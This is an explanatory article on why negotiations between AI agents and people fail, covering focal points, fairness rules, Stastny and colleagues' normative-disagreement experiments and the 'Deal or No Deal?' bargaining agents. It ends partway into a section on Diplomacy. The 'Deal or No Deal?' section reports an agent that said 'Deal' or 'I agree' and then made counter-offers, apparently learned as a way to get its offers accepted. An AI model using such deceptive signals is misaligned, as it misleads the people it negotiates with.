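# Failures of mutual understanding in negotiation between AI agents and humans

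## What a shared convention does in a negotiation

Negotiation is a discussion in which parties who want different things look for terms that each of them prefers to no agreement. Until recently the parties were people, negotiating for themselves or for firms and governments. Some are now AI agents, which are software that acts over several steps on behalf of a person or firm, called the agent's principal. Many of these agents run on a language model, an AI system that is trained on text and reads and writes messages. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists contracts, trade and online shopping among the dealings that language models now take part in.

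An AI agent may bargain with a person or with another agent. In either case, the two sides can miss a deal that would benefit both, or settle for a poor one, because they make different assumptions about what counts as fair, what an offer signals, what they have already agreed, or what the other side is. Such failures have little to do with greed or poor arithmetic. People who learned to bargain in the same market tend to share these assumptions and seldom notice them. An AI agent's assumptions come from its training and instructions, and may not match those of its counterpart.

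### An invented sale

Suppose a carpenter can make a table at a cost of 60, and a customer would pay up to 100 for it. Each side's reservation price is the worst price at which they still prefer a deal to no deal, so the carpenter's is 60 and the customer's is 100. The prices between the two form the zone of possible agreement. A deal at any price in this zone makes the pair 40 better off in total than no deal, and this gain is called the surplus. The price determines only how they divide the surplus. At 80, each side gains 20, while at 70 the carpenter gains 10 and the customer 30. Economists call this a bargaining problem because several agreements would benefit both parties, but the parties prefer different ones.

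Every price in the zone is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no change can make one party better off without making the other worse off. Having no deal is not Pareto-optimal, because both parties would be better off with a deal at many of those prices. When the parties must also settle a second issue, they can agree on a deal that is worse for both than another available deal. Suppose early delivery is worth 15 to the customer and costs the carpenter 5. A price of 80 with late delivery gives each of them 20, but a price of 90 with early delivery would give each of them 25.

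Now the customer opens at 50. He means it as a first move, expects a reply of around 95, and would be content to finish in the seventies. The carpenter comes from a trade in which a first offer is nearly final, so she concludes that he will never reach 60 and leaves. The negotiation ends in an impasse, meaning no deal, and the 40 is lost. If she had shared his habits, the 50 might even have helped him as an anchor, an early number that pulls later offers and the final deal towards it. Anchors can also do harm. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) list stubborn attachment to early proposals as one reason pairs of language models missed the best joint outcome.

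### Why something has to single out a price

*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960) gives the classic account of this difficulty. Suppose the carpenter and the customer know each other's reservation prices. If the price stands at 80, the customer can point out that the carpenter would take 70 rather than lose the sale, and the carpenter can reply that the customer would pay 90. They could have the same exchange at any other price between 70 and 90. What each should demand depends on what the other will accept, which depends on what the other expects the first to accept, and so on without end. Self-interest alone therefore gives neither of them a reason to settle on any particular price in that range.

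According to Schelling, a focal point stops them. This is an outcome conspicuous enough that each expects the other to expect it. He gave a series of puzzles to a sample he admitted was unscientific. In one, two people each claimed a share of $100 without communicating, and neither got anything if the claims totaled more than $100. Thirty-six out of 40 people claimed exactly $50.

People also coordinated when the obvious answer favoured one side. In another game, the players won only if both chose heads or both chose tails. Heads paid player A $3 and player B $2, and tails reversed the amounts. Sixteen of 22 A's chose heads, and so did 15 of 22 B's, even though heads paid them less. If both players had tossed coins, each could have expected $1.25. With the choices people actually made, an A could expect about $1.66 and a B still about $1.25. The habit of putting heads first therefore raised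 the total, and the whole increase went to the A's.

A proposal can become focal simply because it came first. Schelling asked players to pick one of five letters. Two players won prizes only if they picked the same letter, and neither knew the other's prizes. One player named the letter R before the organiser cut off all talk. Five of the eight people in the proposer's position then chose R, as did eight of the nine on the other side.

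In one of Schelling's puzzles, two people with incomes of $100 and $150 had to cover a tax bill of $25, each writing down a share without consulting the other. Five of the six people with the higher income and seven of the ten with the lower one divided the bill in proportion to income, with $15 paid by the higher earner and $10 by the lower. When Schelling added details such as family size and spending habits, most answers from both groups were an equal split. A fairness rule is a principle for choosing among beneficial agreements, and here people's choice of rule depended on which facts stood out.

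These samples are small, and the answers depend on their setting. A majority of Schelling's respondents in New Haven chose the information booth at Grand Central Station as the place to meet a stranger in New York. He later explained in an interview with the Richmond Fed that many of them were students whose dates attended other colleges, and the trains all went to Grand Central. Later students almost never gave that answer. Choosing the booth had been a convention, an unstated rule that parties follow because each expects the other to follow it, and it disappeared when the habits behind it did.

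Schelling thought that shared conventions matter even when negotiators can talk. He observed that long negotiations over complicated formulas often end in equal shares or a round number. A negotiator who retreats from 60 per cent to 50 can make a stand there, but if he retreats to 49, he looks as though he will keep retreating. Schelling supported this half of his argument with observation and analogy, and he allowed that parties who can talk may find different focal points from those who cannot.

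A more recent theory, proposed in *Virtual bargaining* (Misyak and Chater, 2014), tries to explain what makes an outcome obvious. It holds that people who cannot talk do what they would have agreed to do if they had talked. Suppose two players can coordinate either on 10 for one and 1 for the other, or on 5 each. The first option has the higher total, 11, but Misyak and Chater expect people to choose 5 each, since both know that the second player would never consent to 1. *Unwritten rules* (Misyak, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2014) extends the idea to social rules in general, which people obey as if they had discussed them.

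Misyak and Chater tested the theory on a modified Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players who cooperate get 30 each and two who defect get 20 each, but a lone defector gets 40, so standard game theory predicts that both defect. The modified game adds a booby trap, a move that works like cooperation except that its user loses 1 and a defecting partner ends up with minus 100. Two players who both set the trap get 29 each. Standard theory still predicts defection, because each would do slightly better by cooperating without the trap. Two people who could talk would agree to set the trap and take 29 each, since neither could then exploit the other. Participants' choices fitted this virtual bargain well, but not the standard prediction.

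The theory leaves much of the difficulty of haggling over a price unresolved, though. Misyak and Chater set aside the problem of choosing among several stable outcomes, and they doubt that anyone will produce a complete formal theory of open negotiation. The method also works only if both parties imagine the same negotiation. The carpenter imagines one or two serious offers and the customer imagines twenty minutes of haggling, so each could carry out the exercise faultlessly and they could still arrive at different prices. Chater, Zeitoun and Melkonyan make the related point in *The Paradox of Social Interaction* that social interaction in general depends on a common understanding of a situation that is itself ambiguous.

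### Getting a proposal into common ground

Parties who can talk to each other have a way to discover that their assumptions differ. Their common ground is whatever both believe and believe the other to believe, and Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, call the work of establishing it grounding. A speaker contributes to the conversation only once the listener accepts the utterance by giving evidence of having understood it. Both must believe that the listener has understood well enough for the purpose at hand.

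Clark and Brennan open with a recorded exchange in which a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. "Have a car?" she says. He confirms, and she answers no. On their account, he had spoken the words but had not managed to ask her anything until she took up the question. A listener may fail to notice an utterance, notice it without hearing it properly, hear it correctly without grasping what the speaker meant, or understand it. The carpenter heard the number 50 correctly but did not grasp what the customer meant by it, and because she left at once, he had no chance to find out that she had misunderstood.

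Silence is weak evidence of understanding, and Clark and Brennan argue that people ordinarily look for positive evidence: continued attention, an acknowledgement such as a nod, or a fitting reply. In a negotiation, a fitting reply is much stronger evidence than a nod. If the carpenter answers 50 with 95, she shows that she took 50 as an opening offer, whereas "I see" would show the customer only that she heard a number. Exact terms need an even stricter check. In another of the recorded exchanges, a listener repeats a book's identification number and waits for the speaker to confirm it.

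All this takes effort, and people try to keep their joint effort low, so they check little when they think they already agree. This is sensible between old acquaintances but risky between strangers. The medium also affects how much checking people need. Brennan, in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, describes two friends who arrange by email to meet at a restaurant. If the connection is unreliable, they may need more messages or a phone call before they treat the plan as common ground. Yao and colleagues apply the theory to AI agents. They distinguish static grounding, which ties words to a fixed context such as an image or a database, from the dynamic grounding that a negotiation needs, in which the parties build and repair their understanding turn by turn.

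### Lost deals with other causes

Some negotiations would fail even if the two sides understood each other better. If the customer values the table at 55, there is no zone of possible agreement, and the carpenter is right to leave.

Opposed interests can also prevent a deal that both sides understand. Schelling imagines a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000 and who makes an enforceable bet that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Once the seller learns of the bet, she can take $16,000 or lose the sale. But if she has made a similar commitment not to accept less than $19,000, they cannot agree on a price, even if they explain their positions to each other.

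The remaining cause is private information. The customer has a reason to understate what the table is worth to him, the carpenter has a reason to overstate her cost, and sometimes the two pretences leave no room for a deal. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that a better bargaining procedure cannot eliminate this problem. They considered one seller and one buyer who each know their own valuation of an object but not the other's. The valuations are independent and come from overlapping ranges in which every value is possible. If both parties act in their own interest, neither joins at an expected loss, and no outsider subsidises the trade, no procedure can produce a sale exactly when the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

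A simple game shows how large the loss can be. The seller's cost and the buyer's value are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100. Each party writes down a price, and if the buyer's is higher they trade at the midpoint. When each party plays its best reply to the other, a seller with a cost of 60 writes 65 and a buyer with a value of 100 writes 75, so they trade at 70. If the buyer's value is 80, the buyer writes about 62 and there is no sale, although a trade would have produced a gain of 20. In this equilibrium the parties trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 25. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other procedure does better on average, yet this one loses about 16 per cent of the possible gains.

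The theorem does not cover every case. If the seller's cost can only be 1 or 4 and the buyer's value only 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 brings about every worthwhile sale. In *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, McAfee (2007) showed that in a broad class of cases where the median seller's cost is below the median buyer's value, a fixed price can limit the loss to at most half of the possible gains. Even so, bargaining with private values normally wastes some of the gains. Qian and colleagues score bargainers against the full-information optimum and cite the theorem as a reason why they are unlikely to reach it.

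A loss is due to misunderstanding if the parties would have done better had each known what the other meant and expected, without also knowing the other's reservation price. "Better" here means that at least one gains and neither loses. The carpenter and the customer would have done better, since she would have named a price instead of leaving. The buyer who wrote 62 and the seller would not have, because each already knew the rules and how the other would play.

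The question has to be about both parties together, because one of them can benefit from knowing less. In a variant of a puzzle about parachutists who must find each other, Schelling told only one of the two where the other had landed. Most of the uninformed players stayed where they were, and nearly all the informed ones walked the whole way to them. In practice, misunderstanding can also be mixed with other causes. A seller who leaves after a buyer offers 50 may have misread an opening offer, or she may have reasonably inferred what the object is worth to him. Telling these apart would require rerunning the negotiation with the seller knowing the buyer's intention, which is rarely possible with people and much easier with software.

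### Four kinds of mismatch

Parties may disagree about which fairness rule to use. Suppose the carpenter and the customer both know the costs. The customer may propose 80 because it divides the surplus equally, while the carpenter holds out for 90 because she did the work. Both rules are defensible, but each party may take the other's proposal for greed. Designers of AI agents can write such a rule as a formula called a welfare function, and an agent that maximises one welfare function may negotiate with an agent that maximises another.

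The carpenter lost her sale because she and the buyer differed over what a move signaled. Schelling describes a culture in which the words "cross my heart" make an offer binding. A buyer from that culture who says "$16,000, cross my heart" has finished bargaining. In Schelling's example everybody knows who belongs to the culture. A seller who didn't know would take the phrase for cheap talk, a free, non-binding message, and would wait for a concession that would never come.

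The parties can also differ over what they have said and promised. The carpenter says she could deliver on Friday, and the customer takes this as a promise and arranges his week around it. Or two people bargain by post, and each signs a binding offer before the other's letter arrives. Schelling notes that there is then no sale, because neither learned of the other's commitment in time.

Finally, a party may be wrong about who or what the counterpart is. Schelling observes that a purchasing agent authorized to pay at most $16,000 is in a strong position, provided the seller knows of the limit. A seller who thinks the agent is the principal will press for more and lose the sale. There are more ways to make this mistake when one party is a program. A person may expect a program to take offence at a low offer, to forget it, or to bargain much as a person would. A program trained only with copies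 of itself may treat a human partner as another copy.

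## Agents trained on different fairness rules

The economist Alvin Roth and several collaborators studied disagreements over fairness in bargaining experiments that began in the late 1970s. Some pairs failed to agree and got nothing, although any deal available to them would have been better. AI agents trained on different fairness rules can fail in the same way.

### Equal chances or equal money

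*Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Malouf, 1982) describes an earlier experiment by Nydegger and Owen in which ten pairs of students divided 60 poker chips at a table. Each chip was worth 1 cent to one student and 2 cents to the other. The students could have taken 30 chips each, but all ten pairs gave 40 to the student whose chips were worth 1 cent and 20 to the other, so that both received 40 cents.

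Roth and Malouf's own experiment, first published in 1979, produced much less agreement. Pairs who communicated only through computer terminals divided 100 lottery tickets, each of which gave its holder a 1 per cent chance of winning a personal prize. If they did not agree in time, neither got anything. In one game the prizes were $1.25 and $3.75. A player could call an equal split fair because it gave both the same chance of winning, or could prefer to give 75 tickets to the player with the smaller prize, because each would then expect to win about 94 cents.

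The number of tickets a player gets from a deal measures how much the deal is worth to that player, because anyone who prefers a better chance of a prize to a worse one wants more tickets, whatever their attitude to risk. John Nash's theory of bargaining, the leading one, used only such measures, so it predicted an equal split of the tickets whether or not the players knew each other's prizes.

The eight pairs who knew only their own prizes split the tickets almost equally, as Nash's theory predicted, with shares differing by less than three tickets on average. In the 11 pairs who knew both prizes, the player with the smaller prize got about 67 tickets on average and the other about 33. Results also varied far more among these pairs. Knowing both prizes gave the players a second defensible division, and they did not all resolve the conflict between the two in the same way.

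The extra information affected the bargaining only if it was about something that mattered outside the laboratory. *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining* (Roth and Schoumaker, 1982) reviews a follow-up experiment with prizes stated in chips. Some players knew how many chips the other could win but not what those chips were worth. They could have argued for equal chips, just as others had argued for equal money, but they mostly split the tickets evenly.

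Roth and Murnighan (1982), in *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, then separated the effects of each player's knowledge. One player's prize was $20 and the other's was $5, so the $5 player needed 80 tickets for both to have equal expected winnings. The experimenters varied which players knew both prizes. They also told half of the pairs openly which players would know both, while players in the other half heard only that their counterpart might or might not know their prize. Stanford University's *Nash Bargaining* lecture slides give the share of negotiations that ended in an impasse.

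| Who knew both prizes | Players knew what the other knew | Players did not know what the other knew |
|---|---|---|
| Neither player | 14% | 8% |
| Only the $20 player | 20% | 17% |
| Only the $5 player | 19% | 33% |
| Both players | 17% | 26% |

Roth and Schoumaker summarise this result as finding more impasses when players did not know what the other player knew. But the impasse rate was higher only where the $5 player knew both prizes, and it was slightly lower in the other two rows. Only a $5 player who knows both prizes has a reason to demand equal money, and a $20 player who is unsure whether the $5 player knows them may take that demand for a bluff.

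According to *Behavioural Economics* (Crawford, 2013), another set of lecture slides, players used fairness rules to coordinate and chose among the rules that their shared information allowed. They also withheld information to limit that choice. When only the $20 player knew both prizes, and the $5 player knew this, the $20 player usually refused to reveal his own prize. Many $5 players complained in their messages that they suspected unfair treatment, but most settled for 50 tickets because that was the only fair division both players could calculate.

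Two sensible players can still fail to agree. Suppose the $5 player demands either 80 tickets or 50, and the $20 player demands either 50 or 20. They fail to agree only when the $5 player demands 80 and the $20 player demands 50. If the $5 player demands 80 in 60 per cent of games and the $20 player demands 50 in 37.5 per cent, neither can gain by changing how often they make each demand, and 22.5 per cent of games end in an impasse. Roth proposed an explanation of this kind in 1985. According to Crawford, its predictions came close to the observed impasse rates, but a larger experiment later showed that it did not fully explain how those rates vary with the situation.

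Roth and Schoumaker then trained people to expect particular divisions. According to the Stanford University slides, each person played 25 games with prizes of $10 and $40. In the first 15, they played against a computer program that they believed was a person. One group's programs accustomed everyone to a split of about 80 per cent for the $10 player and 20 per cent for the $40 player, while another group's accustomed everyone to equal shares. In the last ten games, people played others from their own group and could see their opponents' recent results. The groups kept their different expectations and earned different amounts.

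People from one group never met people from the other, so the experiment did not show what happens when someone who has learned to expect 80 per cent meets someone who has learned to expect half.

### Four fairness rules as formulas

In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) imagine two companies that train negotiating agents separately and deploy them without first agreeing on a fairness rule. If the companies trained the agents on incompatible welfare functions, the researchers call the result normative disagreement.

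Their simplest game is a variant of Bach or Stravinsky, in which two people want to attend a concert together but prefer different composers. The same situation could also arise between a supplier's agent and a retailer's agent that must each file one of two standard contracts every month. If both file contract B, the supplier gains 4 and the retailer gains 1. If both file contract S, each gains 2. If they file different contracts, neither gains anything.

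Both contracts are Pareto-optimal, and a fairness rule must select one or combine them. In the formulas below, V₁ and V₂ are the expected payoffs of the supplier and the retailer, and d₁ and d₂ are their payoffs without a deal, both 0 in this game.

| Rule | What it requires | Result in the contract game |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | The largest V₁ + V₂ | Contract B: payoffs 4 and 1, total 5 |
| Egalitarian | The largest possible value for the smaller of V₁ − d₁ and V₂ − d₂ | Contract S: payoffs 2 and 2 |
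| Nash | The largest (V₁ − d₁) × (V₂ − d₂) | A shared coin flip: expected payoffs 3 and 1.5, product 4.5 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | (V₁ − d₁) / (V₂ − d₂) as close as possible to the ratio of the largest gains open to each party | The same coin flip: 3 is to 1.5 as 4 is to 2 |

The egalitarian and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules consider only Pareto-optimal outcomes. If the agents use contract B with probability p and contract S otherwise, the supplier expects 2 + 2p and the retailer expects 2 − p. The Nash rule maximizes the product, 4 + 2p − 2p², which is largest when p is one half, so the agents would flip a fair coin. Both must see the same flip, since separate flips would often lead them to file different contracts. Without a coin, the Nash rule does not choose between the contracts, because 4 × 1 and 2 × 2 are equal. Agents that meet every month could also alternate between the two contracts.

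All four rules are impartial, meaning that they give the same verdict if the parties exchange places. This excludes some greedy proposals. If one contract paid 15 and 10 and another paid 1 and 11, no impartial rule would favour the second, even though the party who gets 11 would prefer it. Impartiality also makes symmetric games easy to settle. If one contract paid 3 and 2 and the other paid 2 and 3, every impartial rule would allow a fair coin flip. The agents in the contract game cannot settle it this way, because its payoffs are not mirror images.

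The rules also differ in whether they compare one party's gains with the other's. Suppose the retailer measures its payoffs in units a third as large, so that its 1 and 2 become 3 and 6. The utilitarian total is now 7 for contract B and 8 for contract S, so the utilitarian rule selects S. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules still select the coin flip, because they make no such comparison and their results don't depend on the units.

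Roth's players had faced this choice. Fifty tickets each is the Nash solution, while equal expected money is the egalitarian rule applied to dollars. Maximising total expected dollars would have meant giving every ticket to the $20 player, but the agreements shifted tickets towards the other player. But when Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen (2018) gave pairs a choice of outcomes in which equality and total earnings conflicted, a large proportion chose an unequal outcome with a higher total over an equal, Pareto-optimal one. A company that wanted its agent to follow human standards of fairness would therefore still have to decide which standard to use.

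### How the agents learned

Stastny and colleagues trained agents with two algorithms that other researchers had designed to produce cooperation. Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, or LOLA, adjusts an agent's policy, which determines what the agent does after each possible history of observations. An ordinary learner treats its partner as fixed and moves its policy in whatever direction raises its own payoff. A LOLA learner also takes into account that its behaviour affects what the partner will learn. If each policy had just one adjustable number, θ₁ for the learner and θ₂ for the partner, the update would be:

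θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ · ∂V₁/∂θ₁ + δη · (∂V₁/∂θ₂) · (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂)

The term with δ alone is the ordinary step towards a higher payoff. In the other term, the second derivative measures how a change in θ₁ would alter the direction in which the partner learns. The factor ∂V₁/∂θ₂ measures how much the resulting change in the partner would benefit the learner, and δ and η set the step sizes. A LOLA agent has no built-in fairness rule, but it may learn to behave as if it had one.

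With the other algorithm, approximate Markov tit-for-tat, the designer chooses the rule. Lerer and Peysakhovich introduced it in 2017 as a version of tit-for-tat for games more complex than the Prisoner's Dilemma. Before deployment, the algorithm trains a pair of cooperative policies and a separate punishment policy. During play, the agent compares the reward from the partner's actual move with the reward from the move the cooperative policy would have made. If the comparison indicates that the partner is defecting, the agent switches to the punishment policy for a period it calculates by simulation.

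The original cooperative policies maximised the total payoff. Stastny and colleagues allowed the policies to maximise any welfare function instead. Their experiments used the utilitarian rule and an inequity-averse rule, V₁ + V₂ − β · E|e₁ − e₂|, where e₁ and e₂ are running totals of each party's recent rewards and β sets the penalty for a gap between them. The researchers also made the punishment harsher by using a policy that minimises the partner's reward.

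They used four games. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the obvious cooperative outcome is for both players to cooperate. The Coin Game presents a similar dilemma on a grid, where a red and a blue player collect red and blue coins. A player gets 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. The two therefore do best together when each takes only coins of their own colour.

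The other two games were bargaining problems. One was the repeated game that the contracts illustrate, and the second was a modified Coin Game in which a Cooperation coin and a Disagreement coin appear at the same time. Both players must step onto the Cooperation coin together to collect it, and it benefits one of them more. Only the player whose colour matches the Disagreement coin can collect it. Always taking the Cooperation coin produces the highest total payoff, but an inequity-averse rule lets the disadvantaged player occasionally take a Disagreement coin as compensation.

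To compare the games, Stastny and colleagues needed a score that did not assume one fairness rule was correct. For each rule w, they measured how far the agents had moved from a failure to cooperate towards the best outcome under that rule. They then kept the highest of these figures:

Score = the maximum over w of [w(achieved) − w(failure)] / [w(best) − w(failure)]

In the contract game, agents score 1 if they always agree on B or always agree on S, because B is the utilitarian optimum and S is the best outcome under the inequity-averse rule. They score 0 if they never file the same contract.

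### Success with a training partner, failure with a stranger

Stastny and colleagues tested each agent with the partner it had trained with (self-play) and with an agent from a separate training run (cross-play). In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the original Coin Game, agents typically cooperated in cross-play too. In the two bargaining games, performance fell slightly when the separately trained agents had the same fairness rule and sharply when their rules differed. Language models dividing shared resources, however, have produced the opposite cross-play result.

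In the modified Coin Game, pairs of separately trained tit-for-tat agents scored 0.82 if both were utilitarian and 0.95 if both were inequity-averse. Mixed pairs scored 0.12 in one arrangement and 0.92 when the agents swapped places, probably because the Cooperation coin favours one player. When the utilitarian agent is that player, it insists on the coin while its inequity-averse partner seeks compensation. When they swap places, each agent's rule benefits the other, so they have less conflict.

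Generosity does not prevent failure in the contract game. If the supplier's agent files S to be fair and the retailer's agent files B to raise the total payoff, each has offered the contract that favours the other, but they still get nothing. Two agents that each insisted on the contract favouring their own side would also get nothing, so an outsider who saw only the payoffs could not distinguish the two cases.

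LOLA agents in the contract game settled on B in some training runs and on S in others. Stastny and colleagues sorted the agents by these outcomes and treated pairs from different groups as having different fairness rules. Unsurprisingly, agents used to B failed with agents used to S. The more useful finding is that the same algorithm with the same rewards produced both habits, so two companies could end up with incompatible agents without choosing different rules.

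In the modified Coin Game, LOLA mostly produced egalitarian behaviour. Stastny and colleagues labelled the agents that came slightly closer to the utilitarian outcome as utilitarian, but these differed too little from the rest to cause much additional failure. The researchers also chose training settings by performance in self-play and discarded tit-for-tat runs in which utilitarian training had produced the egalitarian outcome in the contract game. These choices give clean examples of each rule, so the experiments are better evidence that such failures can happen than of how common they would be among deployed agents.

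### Punishing a partner for being fair

A fairness disagreement can prevent cooperation even when an agent does not punish its partner. In the contract game, a tit-for-tat agent does not punish a partner who files the other contract, since the partner gains nothing by doing so. But the agent has learned only to cooperate on one contract and to punish defection, so it cannot try the other contract. It keeps filing its own, and both parties keep earning nothing.

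In the modified Coin Game, an agent may mistake its partner's fairness rule for cheating. When the disadvantaged player takes a Disagreement coin, the move is legitimate compensation under the inequity-averse rule. A utilitarian agent compares it with the move its own cooperative policy would have made, finds that the partner gained at its expense, and begins to punish, which it can do by waiting instead of helping to collect the Cooperation coin. Stastny and colleagues observed agents classifying a partner's actions as defection although the partner was following an impartial rule.

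They also proved that such a conflict can last forever. The proof uses agents that follow their own fairness rule until the partner breaks it once, then always choose the move that most limits the partner's payoff. Two such agents with the same rule get the best outcome under it, because neither ever breaks it.

Suppose the supplier's agent is utilitarian and the retailer's is egalitarian. In the first month the supplier's agent files B and the retailer's files S, so each concludes that the other has broken the rules. Each then punishes the other as severely as it can. The supplier's agent does this by filing B again, which limits the retailer to at most 1 instead of 2, and the retailer's agent by filing S again, which limits the supplier to at most 2 instead of 4. They therefore make the same mismatched filings every month and earn nothing.

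### Keeping several acceptable rules

As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues propose a norm-adaptive agent, which can follow different rules in different circumstances. In their version of tit-for-tat, the designer gives the agent a set of acceptable welfare functions instead of a single one. The agent chooses one to start with, either at random or by an order of preference.

When the partner does something unexpected, the agent first checks whether the partner is following a different fairness rule. If so, the agent draws a rule again from its own set. It switches to the punishment policy only if it detects defection.

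Suppose both agents in the contract game accept the utilitarian and the egalitarian rule, and each picks one of the two at random after every disagreement. They will pick the same rule half the time, so they need two tries on average, and only one pair in 32 would still disagree after five. With ten shared rules, they would match only one time in ten. Stastny and colleagues suggest that an agent with many acceptable rules should favour those that its partner is more likely to hold.

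In the contract game experiments, agents failed to overcome the disagreement only when their sets had no rule in common. A larger set therefore helps only if it contains a rule that the partner also accepts. If one agent accepts only the utilitarian rule and the other accepts only the egalitarian rule, drawing again never changes either agent's rule.

The remedy also worked in the modified Coin Game. The score for the pairing that had scored 0.12 rose to 0.69 when only the inequity-averse agent accepted both rules, and to 0.91 when the utilitarian agent or both agents did. The arrangement that had already scored 0.92 had little room to improve, and its score ranged from 0.85 to 0.95 depending on which agents accepted both rules.

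### How a rigid agent exploits a flexible one

A flexible agent avoids an impasse with a rigid partner by adopting the partner's rule. If the supplier's agent accepts both rules and the retailer's accepts only the egalitarian one, they agree on contract S. The retailer gets the contract it prefers because its agent would accept no other. The supplier earns 2 a month, which is more than it would earn without a deal but half of what it would have earned under B.

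The companies can anticipate this when they decide what kind of agent to deploy. If both deploy flexible agents that are equally likely to settle on either contract, the supplier can expect 3 a month and the retailer 1.5. The supplier could instead get 4 by deploying a rigid utilitarian agent, and the retailer could get 2 by deploying a rigid egalitarian one. If both companies do this, they earn nothing. Schelling's house buyer and seller faced much the same danger when they made incompatible commitments.

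Stastny and colleagues argue that a more sophisticated algorithm could not remove this tradeoff entirely. In an equilibrium, neither party can gain by changing its policy alone. Suppose the retailer's agent uses a policy from an egalitarian equilibrium, in which an egalitarian supplier's agent earns 2. A utilitarian supplier's agent can earn at most 2 against it, because if it could earn more, the egalitarian supplier's agent would gain by switching to the same policy, and the original pair would not be in equilibrium. By the same reasoning, the retailer's agent can earn at most 1 against the utilitarian supplier's agent.

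Both figures are well below the 3 and 1.5 that a shared coin flip would give. If the retailer's agent let the supplier earn more than 2, a supplier could profit by abandoning the egalitarian contract, so the retailer's agent would be open to exploitation. The limit applies even if the agents can exchange messages reliably. Many agents would do worse than the limit because they make no special effort to cooperate with partners who follow other rules.

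### Rewards that both sides must know

All of these experiments assume that each agent knows its partner's rewards. Tit-for-tat agents need that information during both training and play, because without it they could not tell a different fairness rule from defection. Stastny and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may be unrealistic. Companies may train their agents in different simulations of the same market, and they may have reasons to hide what a deal is worth to them.

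Hidden rewards would affect which fairness rule agents choose, as well as how well they detect cheating. In the contract game, the retailer could claim that contract S is worth 4 to it instead of 2. The utilitarian total for S would then appear to be 6 instead of 4, and a utilitarian partner would switch from B to S. Roth's $20 players benefited simply by keeping their prizes secret, because their counterparts could not calculate an equal division of the money.

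The remedy also depends on the designer's foresight, because the designer must list the acceptable rules in advance and program how agents switch between them. Stastny and colleagues suggest training agents that can discuss which principles to adopt, for instance whether a change of units should matter. Separately trained agents could also learn the same convention from records of human behaviour. Neither method would necessarily help agents that accept the same fairness rule but hold different beliefs about the world. A supplier and a retailer who both want to divide the gains equally may still propose different contracts if they expect different sales.

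## Agents trained by self-play meeting human players

The agents Stastny and colleagues trained met only other programs. Other researchers have trained agents against copies of themselves and then had them bargain with people. The early agents did much worse with people than with those copies, because they had learned to expect responses people did not give.

### Dividing books, hats and balls

For *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues recorded 5,808 negotiations between workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. In each negotiation, two people saw the same five to seven items (books, hats and balls) and exchanged typed messages about how to divide them. Each person's values for the items were private and added up to 10 points. When they thought they had a deal, each separately entered the division they had agreed on. Both got nothing if the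 entries differed or if they gave up, which they could do after ten turns.

Because the two sides valued the items differently, a good deal could be worth more than 10 points in total. In one negotiation, the person valued the book at 3, the hat at 1 and each of three balls at 2. The agent valued the book at 6, the hat at 4 and the balls at 0. The agent took the book and the hat for 10 points, and the person took the balls for 6.

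Lewis and colleagues first trained a model to imitate the recorded negotiators. The model wrote fluent English but conceded too easily. They then used reinforcement learning, which makes a program more likely to repeat actions that earn a reward. The agent practised against a copy of the imitation model, and its reward was its own score.

When Lewis and colleagues let both copies learn, the language drifted away from English. The score depends only on the final division, so a garbled phrase that both copies have learned to treat as an offer scores as well as a proper sentence. To limit this drift, they stopped the partner from learning, so the agent had to write messages that a model of English speakers could follow. They also gave the agent one round of imitation training after every four rounds of reward training. Even so, the agent became slightly worse at predicting what people would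 write.

The researchers also added planning. Before each reply, the agent drafted ten messages, simulated five ways the conversation might continue after each, and sent the message with the best average result. They tested the agents in negotiations with the imitation model and with people. The scores below count a failed negotiation as 0.

| Agent | Deals reached with the imitation model | Deals reached with people | Average scores with people (agent, person) |
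|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 87.9% | 76.5% | 4.7, 5.8 |
| Reward training | 89.9% | 67.3% | 4.3, 5.0 |
| Planning | 92.9% | 72.1% | 5.2, 5.4 |
| Reward training and planning | 94.4% | 57.2% | 4.6, 4.2 |

People negotiating with each other reached a deal 80.1 per cent of the time and scored 6.0 on average. The agent with both improvements beat the imitation model by 8.3 to 4.2 and outscored its human partners. But it scored no higher against people than the imitation model did. Its deals were better, averaging 8.0 points, but more than 40 per cent of its negotiations failed. Its tougher bargaining mainly cut the other side's score, from 5.8 to 4.2.

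According to Lewis and colleagues, the agents trained or programmed to pursue points tended to repeat the same demand in different words. This worked on the imitation model, but people often preferred to leave with nothing. The researchers had told these people that their partners were human, so they were not refusing because they thought they were dealing with a machine.

The agent with both improvements also often opened a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer. In the recorded negotiations, such words usually came near the end, and the other side seldom bargained further. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the agent had therefore learned to use them to get its offers accepted. A human partner took "Deal" as acceptance and became frustrated when a new demand followed.

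### Strong among its own kind

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players, each controlling a European power on the eve of the First World War. They compete for 34 supply centres, and a player wins by holding 18 of them. Every turn, all players write orders for their armies and fleets and reveal them at the same time. A unit can move, stay where it is, or support another unit, including another player's. Because units of equal strength block each other, an attack on a defended province usually needs support.

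In Diplomacy, players normally negotiate in private before writing their orders, and nothing binds them to their promises. In the no-press version they cannot send messages and can signal only through their orders, for example by supporting a neighbour unasked. If nobody wins outright, each player's score is the square of their number of supply centres, divided by the sum of all players' squares. Seven equally good players would average one seventh, or 14.3 per cent.

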